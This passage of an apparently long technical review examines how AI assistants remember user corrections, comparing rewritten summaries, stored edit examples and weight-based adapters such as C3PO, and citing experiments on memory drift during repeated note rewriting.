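A careful paraphrase could keep all four, but later merging can still lose them, which is how memory drift happens. Suppose the note begins as "No emojis in emails to the boss". In April the user deletes the exclamation marks from a client report, and the model merges the two into "Keep work writing restrained, without emojis or exclamation marks". In June the user finds a draft of a wedding toast too gushing, and the note becomes "User dislikes emotional or decorative language". Each version is a fair summary of the previous note and the new conversation. But an assistant following the last one would write a very flat birthday message to a friend, and it could not tell from the note that the first correction was about emails to the boss.

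### What summaries do well

Summaries are short. After 20 sessions, the notes in Mehri and colleagues' study averaged 216 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the conversations they summarized totaled about 21,700.

Summaries can also combine signals that are too weak to act on alone. Suppose a user who wants short emails is twice as likely as other users to trim any given draft. One trimmed draft then doubles the odds that the user wants short emails, which is hardly enough to justify a rule. Five trimmed drafts, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which turns even odds into a probability of 97%. A model that summarizes the five drafts together can combine this evidence, which a system that judges each message separately would miss.

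Mehri and colleagues tested their notes with 100 simulated users, each with three preferences, such as answers of at most three sentences or a suggested next step at the end. Every user worked through 20 problems from each of five question sets, one problem per session. If a reply violated a preference, the simulated user made no progress on the problem and corrected the assistant.

With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, the notes lowered the number of corrections from 2.98 to 1.96 per session and raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. With Mem0, whose entries tended to be facts from the conversation, the figures were 2.19 corrections and 43.3%. When the researchers gave the assistant the exact preferences from the start, corrections fell to an average of 1.61, so the notes achieved about three quarters of the reduction that came from perfect knowledge. The remaining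 1.61 corrections were needed because the assistant didn't follow preferences it had been given.

The quality of the notes depends on the model that writes them. With the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, the notes barely reduced corrections (from 2.67 to 2.62) and slightly lowered the share of problems solved. After the researchers trained the model to write notes that covered everything the user had corrected, corrections fell to 2.01.

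The notes' advantage over the original conversations is less clear. An assistant with the notes needed fewer corrections than one that saw the last three conversations on medical questions (1.92 against 2.22), but more on logic questions (1.89 against 1.68), although it solved more of the logic problems. The logic result contradicts Mehri and colleagues' claim that the notes did better on every measure.

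The benchmark is also an easy case for summaries, because the preferences applied in every session and never changed. A summary that left out when a preference applies would not have hurt the assistant's performance.

The researchers also ran a study with 19 volunteers, who worked through three sessions with and without memory. In the third session, the assistant's average score for following their preferences, on a five-point scale, was 3.89 with memory and 2.63 without it in coding, and 4.47 with memory and 2.74 without it in a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The volunteers still found that restating a preference worked better than relying on the notes. The researchers had assigned most of the preferences, so the study mostly did not test the volunteers' own.

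### Training a model to keep the right details

What a summary should keep depends on what the assistant will use it for. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made this the basis of their training. They used a reward model, which scores possible responses by how much a user would like them. Theirs reads a summary z of the user, and it turns the scores r of two responses A and B into a probability:

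P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For example, if A scores one point higher than B, the probability that the user chose A is 0.73. The model that writes the summary earns more reward when the reward model gives a higher probability to the response the user chose, so it learns to include details that help predict choices and leave out the rest. The table shows the percentage of choices that the reward model predicted correctly; guessing would get 50% right.

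| Test | No user information | Past choices shown as examples | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who value either helpfulness or honesty | 58.1 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 69.4 |
| Users who value some of four qualities | 53.5 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Users who like birds or rabbits, after training on cats and dogs | 49.5 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 93.7 |

In the first two tests, ordinary summaries were no better than raw examples, and using GPT-4o to write them didn't help much. Almost all of the gain came from the training. In the third test, even summaries written without the training beat examples, which suggests that a description in words can carry over better to new topics.

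An untrained summarizer can mistake an incidental feature of the chosen texts for the user's preference, much as a model might infer from the emoji correction that the user wants formal prose. In one sample, it wrote that the user wanted "short, factual information" and no detailed anecdotes, although the user's choices depended only on the animal. *RLPF* (2024), an earlier study of user summaries, also found invented details, such as famous films that were not in the user's history.

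These users were artificial and the reward models were small, so a large current model might get more out of raw examples. On real people's choices, from the PRISM dataset, accuracy was 62.9% with the trained summaries and 59.8% without user information. When GPT-4o had the summary, its responses won 72% of comparisons, but the judge was another reward model, trained on users' survey answers about what they valued.

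Gallego tested the guideline files on writing tasks, with a second model giving feedback based on a hidden scoring guide. After two rounds of feedback, three leading models from late 2025 wrote about as well with their notes as when they criticized and rewrote every draft, and at lower cost. Over 12 tasks of mixed types, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and memory and 0.52 with neither. Because the comparison model received no feedback, the result supports remembering feedback in some form, but it can't show that a general principle preserves feedback better than the original words.

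### What repeated rewriting does

The longest of these tests updated the notes 20 times. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed memories through up to 400 updates in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They studied lessons about how to do tasks, not preferences or corrections, so their results apply here only by analogy.

Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and works out how one becomes the other. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons for later use. In the one-pass version it wrote them from all 19 solutions together, and in the streamed version it updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, the one-pass version solved 18 of the 19 puzzles and the streamed version only 10, or 52.6%. The body of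 the paper gives an accuracy of about 54% and a failure rate of about 46%, but the abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the failure rate.

When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% in one pass and 55.8% when streamed. The gap is smaller than in the original run but still clear. The fall from 100% is harder to interpret, because the researchers had chosen puzzles the model had already solved, and the model may fail a puzzle it solved before.

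A larger set of 33 puzzles avoids most of this problem. Without memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% over ten runs and solved every puzzle at least once. After one round of streamed lessons, the average was almost the same, at 55.1%, but the model never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had made it more reliable on some puzzles, but it had stopped solving others. After ten rounds, the average was down to 38.5%, and the model never solved 13 of the puzzles.

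The pattern also appeared in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models a coding agent's tools, let them freely inspect, revise and delete their own notes, and tested each model on 50 puzzles as the notes developed.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Best score reached at | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | Step 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | Step 64 | 48% |
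| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | Step 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | Step 128 | 18% |

All four improved and then declined, though Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. The table somewhat exaggerates the declines because it measures them from the best of several scores, which usually includes some luck. GPT-5.5 dropped by only six puzzles and Claude Sonnet 5 by five. The other two each dropped by 11, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, including Mem0, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting.

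### Where the damage happens

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the experiences themselves were at fault by showing them to the model unchanged, as examples. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of new puzzles without memory and 76.6% with the raw solutions, and the latter score didn't decline as more solutions were added. The researchers then removed parts of the update procedure one at a time.

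| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, while seeing the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Add notes and delete whole notes, while seeing the earlier ones | 64.0% |
| Add notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

The model loses some information as soon as it writes a note, since even the best version with notes scored below the one with raw solutions. When the model updated its notes after every puzzle, seeing the earlier ones lowered its score, probably because it carried old mistakes into new entries. The table only weakly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Forbidding rewriting recovered 6.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs, while hiding the earlier notes recovered another 20. Deleting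 whole notes did no harm and seems to have helped.

Raw records didn't always do better. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone and computer apps, one of the note-writing systems beat them with two of the four models. In that test and two others, the "raw" records were themselves summaries of single episodes, which the system stored separately. Summarizing one episode may therefore be fairly safe, and problems may arise when a model combines several.

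The researchers trace the bad notes to three causes. One is misgrouping, in which the model draws a single lesson from tasks that only look alike. When it had to consolidate after every eight examples, it routinely mixed different types of puzzle, although it could tell them apart when allowed to keep the examples and take more time.

The cause most relevant to corrections is the loss of the conditions under which a lesson applies. As the model smooths and shortens its notes, it drops these conditions, and a lesson about one kind of task reads like general advice. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, "put the object there" and "clean the object, then put it there" call for different steps, and lessons from one misled agents on the other. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, the researchers compared notes built up over 15 tasks with notes written afresh for each task. A judge model found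 that the accumulated notes gained overgeneralized entries about five times as fast.

Overfitting is the opposite error. After the model had seen many puzzles of one type, the notes described those puzzles so closely that the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

### Do task lessons behave like preferences?

Preferences may hold up better because they are shorter than instructions for solving a puzzle, and a user can complain when one goes wrong. Mehri and colleagues' notes showed no sign of a decline over 20 sessions of rewriting. But their simulated users repeated a preference whenever the assistant violated it, which would have repaired a damaged note. Their test also ended before step 32, the earliest point at which any of the four newer models peaked.

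Other differences make preferences more vulnerable. A puzzle comes with worked examples that can expose a bad lesson, though GPT-5.4 was often misled even with them. A request for a birthday message doesn't indicate whether the user wants emojis, so the model has nothing to check the note against. If the message has no emojis, the friend won't complain, and the user may not connect their absence to a correction they made to an email months ago.

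The number of rewrites also depends on how often the user talks to the assistant, not how often they correct it. If the system updates the profile after every conversation, a user who has three conversations a day triggers about 1,100 rewrites a year, each of which could alter a sentence they said once. If each rewrite has an independent 98% chance of keeping the words "to the boss", the chance that they survive 50 rewrites is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

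We can't infer much about preferences from the size of the losses Zhang and colleagues reported. But the same kind of loss can occur whenever a model merges notes about similar situations, and a user's corrections produce many such notes. Conditional preferences are probably most at risk, while a simple one like "User likes short answers" contains much less detail that could be lost.

### Compression without knowing the next request

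Information theory offers a more general explanation. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat every kind of memory compression as a rate-distortion problem, a trade-off between the size of a record (its rate) and the errors that come from using it (its distortion). A system compresses its history H into a memory Z and later uses Z to answer a request Q. The aim is to make the expected error as small as possible while Z stays within a budget of B bits. If Y is the right answer and |Y| the number of possible answers, the probability of error has a lower limit:

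P(error) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂|Y|

Here H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the request but has no memory of the user. Suppose a reply depends on ten independent yes-or-no preferences. There are 1,024 possible combinations, so the uncertainty is 10 bits. With a 4-bit memory, the system makes an error at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 50% of the time, however it uses that memory.

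A summary probably loses "to my boss" because the model has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives. Lack of space can't explain the loss, since a profile of 216 tokens holds far more than 10 bits. In March, the user might next write to the boss or to a friend, and the condition makes a difference only if both cases come up. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that this reduces the useful budget by H(Q), the uncertainty about the request.

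Their other main concern is reversibility, or whether the system can recover what it left out. They predict that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries if a system discards the originals each time, but will stay level if it can look them up. They test this in a small experiment on ordinary hardware, measuring how errors build up as a system repeatedly compresses the same memory.

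Errors can accelerate like this only if earlier ones make later ones more likely, as when a model reads its own vague note and writes a vaguer one. If the losses were independent, as in the 0.98 example, the chance that the condition is gone would rise fastest at the start and then level off.

Zhang and colleagues' figures fit half of the prediction. Accuracy with raw solutions stayed level, as predicted. With streamed notes, it was 51.8% after 100 updates, 41.0% after 200 and 43.2% after 400, so the notes reduced accuracy, but the decline didn't accelerate.

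### Whether users would notice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 participants talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the model received a cumulative summary of the participant's earlier conversations, which the system regenerated at the end of each day. For another group, the model had a profile from a survey, and for a control group it had no memory.

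How competent and useful participants found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The kind of personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice. The study didn't check whether the summaries were faithful, and five days is too short for much drift. Still, users can come to like an assistant more even when it has no memory, so a memory shouldn't be judged by that. How often users have to repeat themselves is a more direct sign of whether it works.

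### Keeping the evidence behind a summary

Colaco and Lahjouji's main advice is never to permanently discard what the system can't easily recover. They recommend storing the original episodes alongside a smaller set of general descriptions. The original corrections take up little room. If a user makes 200 corrections in a year at 25 tokens each, the full set is 5,000 tokens, which fits well within a current model's context window.

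A system could therefore write each new profile from the original corrections instead of revising the last profile. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of one-pass and streamed lessons supports this, as does their finding that larger batches did better. After 400 examples, accuracy was 59.0% with 32 examples per update and 43.2% with one. A new summary can still drop a condition, but the next one may restore it because it is also written from the user's own words.

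Telling the model to distrust its notes is less promising. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt used with their damaged notes, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The improved prompt told the model to treat the notes as tentative hints and to work from the puzzle's own examples. An email request has no such examples, so an assistant that followed this instruction would ignore good corrections along with bad ones.

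Keeping the original corrections also makes it easier for the user to check the summary. A user who sees only "dislikes emojis" on a settings page may well leave it unchanged because it sounds roughly true. If the page also shows the sentence from March, the user can much more easily notice that the summary leaves out the boss.

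## Storing corrections as examples

Users make many corrections without stating the preference behind them. A user who finds an emoji in a draft to their boss may just delete it and send the email. The system can still store the request, the assistant's draft and the version the user sent as an example, and show it to the model when a similar request comes in.

### How an edit becomes an example

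To find the episode again, the system compares the embedding of the original request with that of the new one, usually by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system takes the k episodes with the highest values, often five, and puts them in the context window, each as a draft followed by the user's version. It then adds an instruction to write the new email in light of those edits. The model picks up the pattern from these examples, which researchers call in-context learning.

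An example can carry a preference that the user couldn't put into words, since someone may see that a closing line is wrong without being able to say why. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catch Me If You Can?* that personal style is too nuanced to reduce to a few settings such as tone and formality. Examples also keep quantities that a description can lose. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a model generated the note "the user shortened the summary significantly", but its later summaries didn't get shorter, because the note left out the lengths that the drafts from before and after the edit would have shown.

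If the system stores a correction as an example, as with a sentence stored verbatim, the model can wait to interpret it until it has the new request and perhaps more edits to compare. In the puzzle experiments, too, raw solutions stayed useful while notes written from them got worse. However, a user who opens the memory page finds only old drafts, with no stated preference to correct.

### Edits against descriptions

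Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, directly compared storing edits as examples with turning them into descriptions. In their setting, PRELUDE, an assistant worked through 200 documents, and a simulated user edited each draft. The cost of a draft was its edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that the user would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft y to the final version y′. The aim was to keep the total low:

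total cost = d(y₁, y′₁) + d(y₂, y′₂) + … + d(y₂₀₀, y′₂₀₀)

In one task the assistant summarized articles from five kinds of source, and in the other it wrote emails from four kinds of notes. The user's preferences depended on the kind of source or notes. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages summarized in bullet points and news stories turned into tales for young children. Emails about a personal problem had to be informal, and emails summarizing a paper had to be respectful. The assistant didn't know which kind it had, so it had to work out from the text when each preference applied. GPT-4 played the user and edited a draft only after deciding that it didn't meet the preference.

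Gao and colleagues' own method, CIPHER, stores descriptions:

1. It finds the one or five past documents most similar to the new one.
2. It takes the preference stored with each and, if there are several, has GPT-4 merge them into a short phrase.
3. GPT-4 writes a draft with that phrase in its prompt, and the user edits the draft.
4. If the user changed very little, the system keeps the phrase it has just used. Otherwise, GPT-4 compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the edits.
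5. The system stores the description with the document's embedding and keeps neither draft.

The table shows the total cost for the best version of each method, so lower is better.

| Method | What the model gets | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Explore-then-exploit | One description, inferred from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
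| Continual | One description, inferred again each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| ICL-edit | Five retrieved edits as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CoT-edit | Five retrieved edits, from which it states a preference before writing | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | Retrieved descriptions | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Oracle | The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

For summaries, examples reduced the amount of editing by 20% and CIPHER reduced it by 32%. For emails, examples made almost no difference, while CIPHER reduced editing by 73%. Examples also used about 800,000 tokens on the summaries, compared with about 300,000 for CIPHER. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11. The methods that used a single description for everything did worse on summaries than no learning, which shows that applying a preference outside its scope can make results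 worse.

ICL-edit's poor result on email was probably due more to retrieval than to the use of examples. When CIPHER searched for similar emails, only about 26% of what it found was of the right kind, and picking at random would have given 25%. ICL-edit used the same embedding models, so it was probably showing GPT-4 how the user writes to friends when the task was a report to a superior. CIPHER's success with equally poor retrieval is harder to explain. A wrong description may have done little harm because several of the email preferences, such as "clear" and "respectful", are close to how GPT-4 writes anyway.

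### What later experiments found

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found several problems with PRELUDE. Edit distance was a poor measure of how well an assistant knew the user's preferences (a correlation of −0.43, where −1 would be perfect), and it varied a lot even between drafts written from identical preferences. A draft that was just good enough had an edit distance of zero, the same as an excellent one. Some preferences also overlapped with each other or matched what the model did by default.

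Their replacement, PLUME, has a simulated user write each text from scratch, with preferences chosen to differ from the model's defaults. A judge model then scores how well the assistant's text shows each preference, from −2 to 2. On average over four models from 2024, this reversed the earlier result:

| What the model gets | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's descriptions | 0.14 |
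| PROSE's descriptions | 1.07 |
| The user's texts as examples | 1.37 |
| PROSE's descriptions and the examples | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

PROSE, the researchers' own method, writes a description of the user's preferences, drafts a text from it, compares the draft with the user's text and revises the description up to five times. It then removes any part of the description that the user's other texts don't support.

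The results probably reversed because PLUME treats each kind of text as a separate, known user, so the examples always came from the right situation, whereas in PRELUDE's email task they mostly didn't. The wording of the prompts also mattered. CIPHER prompts the model for a "short phrase" about the user's "generic preference", and a version of the same method with better prompts scored 0.74 instead of 0.14. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, PROSE's descriptions did about as well as examples (1.35 against 1.32).

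Examples worked best for preferences about structure, such as writing in the style of a tweet, while descriptions worked best for preferences about tone, such as being sharply critical. This may be why combining the two did best. Sixteen people who compared texts also preferred the combination to examples alone 69.4% of the time.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users, except for those small panels of judges. Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with 30 real people, who each edited ten summaries to suit either children's television or busy managers. When the system gave the model the person's last five edits, the final draft was not significantly closer to what the person wanted than the first. In a simulation with GPT-4o as the user, the drafts clearly improved after a single edit.

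The null result is weak evidence, because only 13 people used the version with examples and the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 who finished. A method that kept a running list of preferences improved significantly, but only eight people used it, and they seemed tired and mostly just cut sentences.

People editing drafts often removed sentences without rewording anything, while GPT-4o rewrote freely, and its versions for children were almost twice as long (157 tokens on average against 88). Its style was also more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn. A real person may stop editing once a draft is good enough, so an edited email can contain many phrases that the user tolerated but would never have chosen. A model that imitates the email will learn those phrases too.

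### What a model learns from an example

A model could use stored examples by working out a rule that explains them, or by treating a new request like the examples it most resembles. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, designed a test to distinguish these two methods. Their test used abstract patterns, but it can easily be restated using emails.

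| Recipient | Occasion | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Birthday | User kept it |
| Friend | Deadline | User kept it |
| Boss | Deadline | User deleted it |
| Boss | Birthday | ? |

The simplest rule that fits the first three rows is that emoji use depends on the recipient, so the birthday email to the boss should have none. If the model instead goes by similarity to the examples, it is equally likely to include emoji or leave them out, because the new email shares its recipient with one example and its occasion with another.

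Small transformers (the type of network behind language models) followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but only about half the time when the examples were just in the context. But small transformers that had been trained on sequences requiring a rule also applied rules to examples in the context. A language model with 70 billion weights did so to some extent, while one with a billion hardly did. Chan and colleagues did not test how the language models used information in their weights. Current models have had far more training, so they probably apply rules more.

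But a model that infers a rule from examples may infer the wrong one. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 sixteen examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one test, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. The researchers then tested the model on positive restaurant reviews, for which the two rules give different labels, and its answers strongly favoured sentiment. In tasks that required comparing two texts, the basic version of GPT-3 tended to rely on surface features, such as how many words the texts shared, while a version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning.

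The emoji correction can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose two drafts to the boss each ended with a cheerful line containing an emoji, and the user deleted that line both times. The finished emails have no emoji, but each is also only two sentences long. A model given these emails may infer that the user wants short emails to the boss, and leave important details out of the next project report.

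Bayes' rule shows why that mistake is reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user who objects only to the emoji deletes the whole line with probability 0.3 and otherwise deletes just the emoji, while a user who wants shorter emails deletes the line with probability 0.6. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then after two deletions of the whole line the odds for the emoji explanation become (0.3 / 0.6)² = 1/4. The correct explanation then has a probability of only 20%.

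A contrasting example fixes this. Suppose the assistant then drafts a 300-word report to the boss, and the user deletes only the emoji. Someone who objects to emojis might do this with probability 0.6, and someone who wants short emails with probability 0.02. The odds of the correct explanation, that the user objects to emojis, rise by a factor of 30 to 7.5 to 1, which makes it 88% likely. An email to a friend in which the user left the emoji alone would also help establish the scope of the preference.

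A memory system can easily miss these contrasts. If it stores only drafts that the user changed, it has no record of the emoji the user left in the email to the friend. And a search for similar requests may find the two short emails but not the long report. A safer design would link a contrasting example to the ones it clarifies and retrieve them together.

Contrasting examples may not be enough when a model has a strong leaning. Si and colleagues tried to steer the instruction-trained GPT-3 towards the less usual of two features. With ambiguous examples, it used that feature 30.5% of the time. Contrasting examples raised this to 51.6%, and a short explanation beside each example raised it to 64.3%. GPT-3 is long out of date and current models may need less help, but the result is a good reason to store the drafts together with any explanation the user gave.

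### Which examples to show, and when to show none

Newer models can imitate a person's style from a few texts, but how well depends on the kind of writing. Wang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on the writing of 400 ordinary authors. For each author, they gave the models five texts and asked for a new one with given content. They trained a classifier to judge whether two texts had the same author, and it judged about 96% of the models' emails to be by the person imitated, but only 17% to 21% of their blog posts. Without the examples, the figures were about 85% and 8% to 10%, so much of the success with emails didn't depend on the examples.

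Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing examples on the same topic as the new text, roughly as an embedding search does, made some results worse. A classifier that guesses the author from a list placed the right person in its top five for 69% of the emails written using random examples, but only 36% of those written using examples on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suspect that texts on a single topic show too little of an author's range. A measure based on countable features of style barely changed (from 72% to 70%), so the real loss may be smaller. Still, for an email to the boss about a late invoice, another email to the boss is the useful example, even if it covers a different topic.

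*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many records an assistant should see. The records were users' past actions, such as rating products or writing headlines, rather than corrections. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, when given a fixed number of records.

| Records shown | Quality index | Outputs worse than with no records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | – |
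| 1 | 97.6 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.5 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.7 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.9 | 31.7% |

Average quality peaked at five records, but by then the records were making almost a quarter of the outputs worse. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small program, ENOUGH, to choose from 20 retrieved records. It adds them one at a time and can stop at any point, including before the first. In training, it learned from combinations of records scored roughly as follows:

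value = gain + 0.4 × specificity − 0.1 × cost

The gain is how much more probable the records make the user's actual answer. The specificity is how much more the user's own record helps than a similar record from someone else, and the cost is the length of the records. (The program rescales all three to make them comparable.)

The specificity term is included because a past email can help simply by being a good email. When the researchers replaced the chosen records with similar ones from other people, the model kept more than half of the gain (0.024 out of 0.041 per token). An improvement after adding examples therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the user. Most other experiments with examples in this area lack such a control.

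ENOUGH scored highest in all 24 comparisons with other methods, and its records took up about 510 tokens, compared with 905 for the strongest of those methods. When the researchers made it add three more records past the point where it had stopped, the additions were worthwhile in 9.9% of cases and made the output worse in 35.9%.

Stopping early is riskier for corrections, because the assistant can repeat a mistake the user has already fixed. A missing headline only makes the next headline slightly less personal. The researchers estimate that ENOUGH stopped too early 8.8% of the time. A system could reduce the risk by always including corrections that clearly apply and leaving only the other records to a program like ENOUGH.

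### From imitation to internalized preference

A model can copy the wording of an example without learning what made it right. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness, since it rewards the model for reproducing the user's exact words. *MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that uses the user's text as a hint instead.

The same model plays two roles. As the student, it sees the user's past texts and a new request, and writes its own answer. As the teacher, it also sees what the user really wrote. At each word of the student's answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the two roles give to every possible next word, and adjusts the weights to bring the student's closer to the teacher's. If T and S are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the program reduces

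JSD(T, S) = ½ KL(T ‖ M) + ½ KL(S ‖ M)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the total is zero when teacher and student agree. Suppose the student has finished an email to the boss and is about to add an emoji. The teacher is given the user's version, which has no emoji, and assigns the emoji a lower probability, so training lowers the student's probability too. The student doesn't have to adopt the rest of the user's wording.

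Lai and colleagues tested MIRROR on abstracts, headlines and paper titles, using two small models. They scored the abstracts by word overlap with the author's own. With the smaller model, MIRROR scored 0.397, compared with 0.381 for retrieved examples, 0.376 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.308 for a separate adapter per user. With the larger model, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly higher than MIRROR (0.406 against 0.403). A variant that also trains on key terms from the user's text scored 0.420. MIRROR also lost less of its ability on unfamiliar tasks than the fine-tuning methods did.

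Imitation raises word-overlap scores, so word overlap is an odd measure for a method meant to go beyond imitation. When a judge model scored the larger model's headlines for content and style, it rated them worse after training, with 3.27 for the untrained model, 3.02 for MIRROR and 3.13 for the variant.

"Internalized" also needs qualification, because MIRROR trains one shared model on texts from many users, and that model still receives the user's past texts whenever it writes. It mainly learns to make better use of a person's history. If a user deletes an emoji today, the system would still have to store that edit and retrieve it before writing the next email to the user's boss.

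## Storing corrections in the model's weights

An assistant that works from stored examples has to find the right ones before it writes each email. A system can avoid this search by training the user's corrections into a small adapter and loading it whenever the user opens a conversation. This saves space in the context window, but the user can no longer read what the system has stored.

### From a correction to an adapter

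Training usually takes many examples, but a correction is a single sentence or edit, so the system first has to turn it into training data. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes two ways to use an edited draft. The system can train the model to reproduce the user's final version, or pair that version with the assistant's draft and train the model to prefer the user's. In ordinary preference training, the model writes both responses independently. Here one response is an edit of the other, so if the user deleted only an emoji, the two are otherwise almost identical, which makes it clearer what to change.

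In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) made the pairs even more precise. Annotators marked the parts of a response they liked or disliked and explained why, and the model rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a pair of texts that differed in one place. Training on these pairs worked better than training on pairs in which the whole response had changed.

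A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). Let y⁺ be the email without the emoji and y⁻ the email with it. The original model gives them probabilities π₀(y⁺) and π₀(y⁻), and the model in training gives them π(y⁺) and π(y⁻). The training program reduces

loss = −log σ(log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)])

where σ again turns a difference into a number between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the email without the emoji and halves that of the other, the difference becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

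With a LoRA adapter, the provider stores each user's trained matrices, B and A, in a file and adds their product to the shared weights when that user sends a request.

### C3PO: training a correction with its limits

A model can't learn where a preference stops applying from one pair of emails to the boss. Stephan and colleagues designed C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization) to solve this problem, starting from a single sentence of feedback.

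GPT-4 first lists categories of requests the feedback might apply to and writes in-scope prompts for each, such as a request for an email to the boss about Friday's deadline. It then writes near-scope prompts, such as a request for an email to a client about the boss's schedule. The out-of-scope (unrelated) prompts come from an existing collection of general questions.

The model in training answers all of these prompts as it normally would. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback, which produces a preference pair. For the other two kinds, the system keeps only the normal answer, because that is the behaviour it wants to preserve. The combined loss is

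loss = DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ × SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ × SFT(near-scope)

The first term trains the model to prefer the revised answers. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is −log π(y), where y is the original model's answer, so it is small as long as the trained model still assigns that answer a high probability. The second term therefore preserves the model's general behaviour, while the third trains it to distinguish an email to the boss from one that only mentions the boss. λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly each of these terms counts.

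The protection shouldn't be too strict. When the trained model had to match the original's probabilities for every possible next word on these prompts, it followed the feedback much less well where the feedback did apply.

In this design, GPT-4 decides the scope of the correction when it sorts prompts into kinds. If it counts an email to the whole team with the boss copied as in-scope, the adapter will learn to leave out emojis there too, and the user will have no "applies to" field that would show this. The quality of the revised answers is also limited by how well the model understands the feedback. Stephan and colleagues show that, with one setting of the method, a model that perfectly optimized the DPO term would behave exactly as the original model does when it revises its answers with the feedback in its prompt.

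The researchers tested C3PO on 100 pieces of feedback, writing half themselves and using GPT-4 to write the rest. The in-scope score measures how much better each new response follows the feedback than the original model's response does. Its maximum is 1, and it is negative if the new response follows the feedback worse. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the same difference, whether positive or negative, so lower is better.

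| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Supervised training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, with examples of behaviour to preserve | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Prompting followed the feedback best, but it changed the model's behaviour a great deal where the feedback didn't apply. C3PO kept 83% of prompting's adherence with only 30% of its unwanted change. Some of C3PO's unwanted change, which scored 0.150, may be noise, because the score counts differences in both directions and two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance.

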